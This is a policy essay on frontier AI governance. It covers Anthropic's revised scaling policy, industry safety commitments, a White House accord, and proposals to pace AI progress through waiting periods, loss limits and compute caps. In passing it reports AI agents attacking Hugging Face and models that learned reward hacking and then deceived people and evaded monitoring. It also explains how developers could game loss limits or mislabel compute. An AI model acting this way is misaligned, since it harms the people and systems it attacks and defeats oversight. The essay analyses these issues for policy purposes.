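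David Sacks, who had objected to Anthropic's draft bill, called Amodei's November proposals for legislation "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term means that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Karpf similarly writes that Anthropic supports only regulation that would give it an advantage. But Karpf wants the government to be tougher on the whole industry, while Sacks wants fewer rules.

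Their suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether a particular rule is good, because a rule can help Anthropic and also prevent accidents. Karpf's main point is stronger. Amodei himself moved towards it in November, when he proposed laws requiring testing, audits and embedded evaluators, which would be unnecessary if competition for staff and customers were enough to make companies adopt these safeguards.

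### How Anthropic's promise to halt changed

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on those of biology laboratories, and required stronger safeguards at each level. Its most important consequence, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was that Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. This promise was rare because the company accepted in advance that it might have to stop while its rivals continued.

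The policy led Anthropic to adopt safeguards that no law required. In May 2025, the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make weapons of mass destruction, so it released the model with the stricter protections of the third level, including filters like those it had described that January. But eight days before the release, it had made the policy easier to satisfy by narrowing the third level's security standard to exclude some threats from sophisticated insiders.

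Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise to halt development. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also blamed the lack of effective regulation, in a statement reported by Firstpost. According to TIME, the company still promised to delay development if, in its own judgement, it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

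Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It adds a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside reviews, and an appendix covers commitments that depend on competitors. These additions have been useful. For example, METR criticized Anthropic's staff survey in a review of one of the risk reports. But publishing a report about a danger does not oblige the company to stop. Anthropic issued version 3.1 in April and updated its policy page in May.

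Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he preferred that it do so openly rather than quietly break them later. Others felt misled, including one reader in a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* who recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

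Anthropic's reasoning fits the race model, in which a team that stops alone loses the prize without making its rival any safer. But Anthropic knew about its competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and outsiders now have less reason to rely on its next promise. Anthropic now says it would expect to pause if others verifiably did, which resembles the strategy of copying a rival. This position could become a binding promise only if the companies agreed on terms and penalties, and American antitrust law makes such an agreement risky.

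Other companies had left themselves similar ways out of their commitments. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, barred the company from releasing models whose risk remained "high" after safeguards, and from further developing those whose risk remained "critical". The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, but a reckless company could still lead a more careful one to lower its standards.

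### How companies have scored on shared promises

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made commitments to the White House that included testing their models before release, sharing information about risks and protecting their model weights from theft. Jennifer Wang and colleagues later scored each company on what it had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. For protecting weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Some of those companies may have good security they haven't disclosed, so the scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. This is still a failure of the commitments, because companies face little pressure to keep promises that nobody can check.

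At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the following February. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. Twelve companies eventually published frameworks. In 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, assessed these frameworks against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave them scores ranging from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies said clearly what level of capability would make them pause.

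Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company could reach 52% by adopting the best practices already found in the twelve frameworks. If the race to the top worked as well as Amodei believes, companies should have copied more of these practices. The frameworks were still fairly new, however, and twelve companies had one, up from none in early 2023.

Companies and their critics have also disagreed about what the companies promised. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its safety documentation until weeks later. In August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google maintained that it was honouring them, and the commitments included no arbiter to settle the dispute.

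The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers what companies do as well as what they promise. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including Meta and xAI, received a D or D−. No company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so its choice of criteria is open to dispute, but the gap between the leaders and the rest is consistent with the other two studies. Good practice has spread among a few companies that compete for the same researchers, but much less to other companies.

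### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The newest set of promises followed the escapes and break-ins of 2026. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. They agreed to four layers of control:

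1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems are fixed.

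The Accord's structure is sensible and addresses failures that had already happened. A separate team with a duty to follow up on alerts might have stopped OpenAI's test before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The Accord is also broader than the use of embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI because it includes companies that had been less open to outsiders.

The original text set no dates, but on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that each company must form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January. The companies must therefore hire their auditors before agreeing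 on the standards the auditors will apply.

Companies face no penalty for breaking the Accord, and its published terms don't require them to hold back a model that fails its audit. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The Accord does say that laws might eventually make sense. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

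Older laws may still penalize a company that advertises a safeguard it does not have, because the company can be sued for deceiving the public. California's case against OpenAI includes such a claim. These lawsuits work best against precise public promises, so the older laws, like SB 53, give companies a reason to make vague ones.

The chemical industry tried something similar after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. American manufacturers adopted a code called Responsible Care, at first without outside audits or penalties. In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with other chemical companies and found that members had reduced their pollution more slowly. Some companies may have joined to benefit from the code's reputation while relying on other members to make the improvements.

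Self-policing has worked better in nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators founded an institute that inspects and grades every plant. Its grades affect insurance premiums, executives learn how their plants compare with others, and a federal regulator can shut a plant down. Unplanned shutdowns became much rarer over the following decade. The Accord provides for auditors, which Responsible Care at first did not, but it has no equivalent of the insurer or regulator that puts pressure on nuclear operators to act on the institute's grades.

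### Whether rules create demand for safer designs

Carvão expects regulation to give companies a reason to pay for safer kinds of model. So far, companies have responded to AI laws mainly by producing the safety frameworks, reports and audits those laws require. No major developer has replaced its language models with one of Carvão's preferred designs to comply with a law.

Anthropic's filters are better evidence for Carvão's idea. The company's own policy barred it from releasing a sufficiently dangerous model without strong protection against jailbreaks, which gave its researchers a clear target and a commercial reason to reach it. They built filters that worked, and a year later eliminated most of the extra computation the filters required. The rule was voluntary, but while it lasted it had the effect he hopes laws will have. The researchers met it by adding a safety tool around the model,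 leaving the model's design largely unchanged.

In 1970 the US Congress required carmakers to cut two major exhaust pollutants by 90% within about five years. Existing engines could not meet that target, and Congress left the method to the engineers. The companies protested that the target was impossible, and regulators postponed the deadline, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year. The industry met the full standards around 1981.

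Power stations show that the design of a rule affects what companies invent. In 2003 the economist David Popp studied patents for scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from a coal plant's smoke. Before 1990, American rules effectively required new plants to install scrubbers that removed a fixed share of the sulphur. Inventors made the equipment cheaper but had no reason to make it remove more. A law passed in 1990 instead made plants hold a permit for every ton they emitted and let them sell permits they did not need. After that, new inventions also increased the share of sulphur that scrubbers removed.

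This suggests that a law requiring AI companies to produce risk reports will mostly create demand for people who write them. A law that capped the success rate of prompt injection against agents with access to bank accounts could create a market for designs such as CaMeL. Regulators could lower the cap as the designs improved. They could test compliance with attackers who adapt to each new defence, since companies would otherwise train their agents to pass a familiar test.

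The comparison does not hold for the dangers that most worry supporters of a pause. An inspector can put a probe in an exhaust pipe and measure carbon monoxide, but nobody has an equivalent test for whether a highly capable model would try to escape human control. Until researchers develop one, a law can reward companies for containing their models and making them easier to inspect, but it cannot reliably reward the company whose model is safest.

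## Slowing development without stopping it

Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without halting development. If nobody can yet tell whether a highly capable model is safe, slower progress could give testing and safety research time to catch up. Pacing is less restrictive than a pause because training continues, but it would slow even a developer that had followed every safety rule.

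In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*), but did not yet ask for a slowdown.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) compares pacing to "flattening the curve" and prefers it to a pause because developers might resume in a worse position after a pause. In mid-November he complained that "no one knows what that means" in practice. By the end of that month there were three fairly specific answers: a waiting period, a limit on pretraining loss and a cap on the computing power companies use for research.

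### Why Amodei changed his mind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023 because developers could not have used the time well. That year's models could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone much. He compared studying alignment on them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong.

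This is a reasonable point about alignment research, but the pause proposed in the 2023 letter was also meant to give legislators time to write laws. They could have used that time whatever the models were like.

Amodei changed his mind for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment would greatly reduce the risk.

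His plan has three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevents such agreements. Third, the United States and other democracies would seek an understanding with authoritarian governments, above all China, while keeping their export controls.

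In his November essay, Amodei added five principles for legislation:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Embedded evaluators get roughly the access of an employee.
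4. A speed limit prevents "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement.
5. Models may not pass certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

The speed limit and the capability thresholds are the parts that would slow development. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes Amodei as wanting federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", and as saying that compliance should not shield a company from lawsuits. This position is quite different from the draft bill Anthropic was circulating in October, which would have displaced state laws on catastrophic risk.

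Amodei still calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

### Too little, or too much

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September plan to slowing to 50. After the November essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 would have been more accurate. He wants the driver to stop, whatever the other drivers do.

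The AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, also wants a halt first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter, so a purely domestic slowdown would be too short.

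The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how long alignment will take. Pacing could be most of the solution if a year or two is enough, as Amodei hopes, but it would mainly postpone the disaster if alignment takes ten years. There is little evidence for either estimate, since nobody has yet aligned the kind of system they are worried about.

Others want no slowdown at all. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, recalls that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the September essay within hours, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented and Washington called it a hoax. People who think the catastrophic risks are imaginary see any delay as a loss with no benefit.

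Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, and preparing to sell shares to the public, when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. A slowdown tends to favour whoever is ahead. But Anthropic has made some sacrifices itself. It postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors do not seem to have expected these measures to hurt the company much.

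### A wait before a model helps build its successor

Amodei's speed limit is a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work.

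Research continues during the wait because the company keeps using its previous model. Suppose that the previous model makes research 1.8 times as fast as people working alone, and the new one makes it twice as fast. In 60 days with the previous model, the company does what would take 54 days with the new one, so it loses six days. If the new model would have made research three times as fast, the company loses 24 days. The rule therefore slows a company most when its models improve in large jumps, which is when a delay is most useful.

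The wait applies to each new model, but the total delay is still modest. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated the rule with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Amodei had hoped for a year or two. If the delay kept growing in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months. The two results suggest that the wait would have to be longer, since each day of waiting added 2.6 days of delay in the 14-day case but only 2.1 in the 60-day case.

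Lifland reports similar results. A 60-to-90-day wait starting in January 2027 would delay AI that matches the best human AI researchers by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining would gain only two or three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low.

All these numbers come from one model with wide uncertainty, built by a group that wants a much stronger slowdown and so has a reason to find this one inadequate. But Lifland assumed, in the proposal's favour, that the wait would apply to every small improvement. Amodei's rule covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company could produce a string of modest upgrades and argue that none was significant.

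The Keeping Human Control of AI Act, a California bill introduced on 8 December 2026, is stricter. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would make developers wait for a set period after last changing a frontier model's weights before using the model to automate frontier research. During that period, they could still train the model further, evaluate it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. The bill would apply from April 2027 to companies that spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. The AI Futures Project advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, so its praise for the bill is not independent.

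### Shared limits on pretraining loss

When a model predicts text, it gives each possible next token a probability. Its loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the token that came next, and developers average this over a long text. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a 60% chance would have a loss of 0.51. Perplexity, the term OpenAI uses, expresses the same quantity on a different scale.

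In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on some of OpenAI's own code. He proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. The proposal is urgent partly because the loss has been falling faster. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year since February.

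One clear advantage of a loss limit over a compute threshold is that it measures what training achieved. An efficient model can stay below California's compute threshold, as most of Anthropic's 2026 models did, but efficiency does not help it avoid a loss limit. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a METR researcher makes the same argument, noting that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

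Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's data but saw three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. One is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the scores Kaplan cited from Anthropic's internal capability index. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese commentary, adds the losses.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
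|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was the more capable model. Similarly, the capability scores of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models rose from 130 to 140 between versions 3.5 and 3.7 with almost no change in loss. Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws based on the scale of pretraining would become less effective as companies found other ways to improve their models. Pachocki acknowledged that a loss limit could miss such improvements and that losses are difficult to compare between companies.

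Kaplan also objects that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite, because it would give zero probability to a letter that does occur in text, but it could still be extremely capable.

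A developer could make the trick harder to notice by training its model to give a one-in-a-million chance to a symbol that makes up 1% of the test text. Each appearance would add about 13.8 to the total loss, raising the average by nearly 0.14. If OpenAI's figures also use natural logarithms, this increase would hide most of a year's progress at the recent rate. Auditors could look for such tricks in the training code and data, or briefly retrain the model to recover hidden abilities. But companies also have honest reasons for changing how they divide text into tokens and what they train models to predict, so Larsen and colleagues expect some cases to be unclear.

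Kaplan's most serious objection is that the limit might make models more dangerous. A company that cannot improve its pretraining will put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a model can learn to earn rewards in ways nobody intended. In 2025, Anthropic found that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring in other situations. The company trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and says it has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Similarly, OpenAI's training had rewarded earlier cheating by the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

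Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but harder to measure. METR's study of Anthropic, for instance, left a wide range of possible values for the speedup.

Larsen and colleagues still favour a loss limit, since companies could improve a flawed standard once it was in place. They worry more that developers would keep discovering better training methods without using them, then leap ahead when somebody lifted or broke the limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes a similar concern to Anthropic. Larsen and colleagues also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, in which case it is too late to limit only pretraining.

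### Moving computing power from research to customers

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit the share of a company's computing power that goes into making its models more capable. The company could keep all its chips, but it would have to use more of them for something else. They illustrate the shift with a hypothetical company:

| Use of computing power | Without pacing | With pacing |
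|---|---|---|
| Improving capabilities, including customer use that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

This should cost a company less than a pause, because customers pay for much of the computing power it moves. The public would get more use of today's models but would wait longer for better ones.

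Each company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it and with what code and data, so that the cap could be enforced. People and AI classifiers would sort the jobs. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Any work that makes models more capable would count towards the cap, even if it also made them safer. This would prevent companies from avoiding the cap by presenting capabilities work as safety work, but it would also discourage safety research that makes a model more useful.

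Dean and Larsen admit that a company determined to cheat could defeat this basic scheme. They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to evade the cap. This figure assumes those measures work and does not come from a trial. If the 6% is a share of a company's total computing power, a company with a 15% cap could be using 21%, two fifths more than the rules allow.

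They worry most that a company will mislabel research or use outside computing power that the logs do not cover. As one check on mislabelling, the company would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capped category, chosen at random in proportion to the computing power they use. If 10% of that computing power actually went into improving capabilities, the sample would include at least one disguised project about 96% of the time. If the share were 2%, the chance would be about 45%. In either case, somebody would still have to recognise the project from its description.

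Companies may not welcome such an audit. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities during METR's study, and a cap would require that information.

The cap is expected to cause a much longer delay than a waiting period would. Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), a companion post, estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would postpone the "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI research, by about a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover and would use the year to arrange a more durable agreement. Capabilities could also jump once the cap ended, as they could after a pause.

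elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both. The cap slows research immediately, while the wait has more effect in the long run. California's SB 27 combines them in this way.

### Learning by building and learning by waiting

Economists have studied when a speed limit is better than other kinds of regulation. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, distinguish two ways to find out whether a technology is dangerous. People can learn by doing, which means building or using the technology on a larger scale, but this risks irreversible harm. They can also learn by waiting for its effects to become clearer, but this delays the benefits.

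Suppose a technology has a 60% chance of being good. At full scale it brings society 10 units of benefit a year if it is good and 10 units of harm if it is bad. At half scale, the figures are 5 and 5. Nobody can reduce the scale later. Over two years, society can expect these totals:

| Choice in the first year | If waiting reveals the truth | If only building reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 2 |
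| Half scale | 5 | 5 |
| Full scale | 4 | 4 |

For example, half scale yields 1 in the first year. In the second year, society gains an average of 6 from expanding a good technology and loses an average of 2 from being stuck with a bad one. The total over both years is 5.

A halt is best if people can learn about the danger just by waiting, and a slowdown is best if they have to build something to learn about it. The second case is close to Amodei's argument about 2023, when he thought researchers had too little to study. But a company that suffers only half the harm would expect a payoff of 8 from going straight to full scale and at most 7 from anything else, so it would choose full scale in both cases.

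Koh and Sanguanmoo consider a regulator that knows a company is too eager in this way, but doesn't know what the company is learning or exactly how eager it is. They propose an adaptive speed limit, in which the regulator sets a maximum scale for each period and revises it as its own evidence changes. The company pays nothing below the limit and may not exceed it. The regulator sets the limit at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself.

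Their first theorem shows that no system of taxes, subsidies or limits gives society a better worst-case guarantee. This is mainly because the company is more eager than society, so if it voluntarily goes slower than the limit, it must have learned something that would also make society want to slow down.

The second theorem assumes that the technology can have only a finite number of levels. In that case, the adaptive speed limit is the only system with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace. This matters because a company that expects the policy to change may adjust its behaviour to influence the change.

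These theorems support pacing less than the paper's title suggests. The model has one company and no rivals, so it does not cover a race. It assumes that the regulator can see how far the technology has advanced and can enforce the limit, but Pachocki and Kaplan cannot yet agree on how to measure an AI model's progress. A speed limit can also be zero for several years, so the theorems are compatible with a pause. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should set them. In June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, they called the 2023 letter premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm.

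An earlier paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), considered only learning by doing. It found that the best guarantee came from a fixed fee for taking part, no further tax as development proceeds, and a hard quota on how far development can go. Because the company pays nothing extra to continue, the fee does not distort its reaction to bad news. The quota protects society if the bad news comes too late or not at all.

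A tax that rises steadily with development can fail badly. Each month without a disaster makes the company slightly more confident, perhaps just enough to keep paying, even though society would want to stop on the same evidence. If the eventual harm is rare and enormous, such as an epidemic, there is no limit to what society can lose. This is a good argument against relying on fines or a tax on computing power to control the most dangerous research. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that a regulator that is also learning should adjust the quota as its beliefs change, which requires expertise.

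### Checking a slowdown across borders

The United States could probably begin slowing AI development without China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. If American companies used 15% of theirs to improve capabilities and Chinese companies used 66%, the Americans would still have about twice as much for that purpose. That lead would disappear if China pooled its resources and American companies did not, because four equal American companies would each have about half as much computing power for improving capabilities as a single Chinese project.

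Lifland and colleagues add that a domestic slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer new methods to steal. But a slowdown that has to last for years would still need an agreement. Parekh reports that Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

A slowdown would be harder to check than a halt, because inspectors enforcing a cap on research need to know what each computing job is for, not just whether a large training run is taking place. The same chips can serve customers or run experiments, and may use about the same amount of electricity for both. To tell the difference, foreign inspectors would have to see logs, code and data that companies hide even from one another. A waiting period would also be hard to check, because a government could conceal its newest model and use it for research.

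Better algorithms make these problems worse. Performing 10²⁶ operations in a month takes nearly 100,000 H100 chips, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues assumed, about 11,000 chips would be enough after two years and about 1,200 after four. A site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide, but one with 1,200 could pass for an ordinary data centre. Limits on loss or capability would still apply to a model trained there, but inspectors could enforce them only if they knew the model existed.

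Talks between the two governments are much less detailed than this. During a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help keep an accident from becoming a diplomatic crisis, but it would not show either country how fast the other was advancing. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, so inspectors would have nothing to check.
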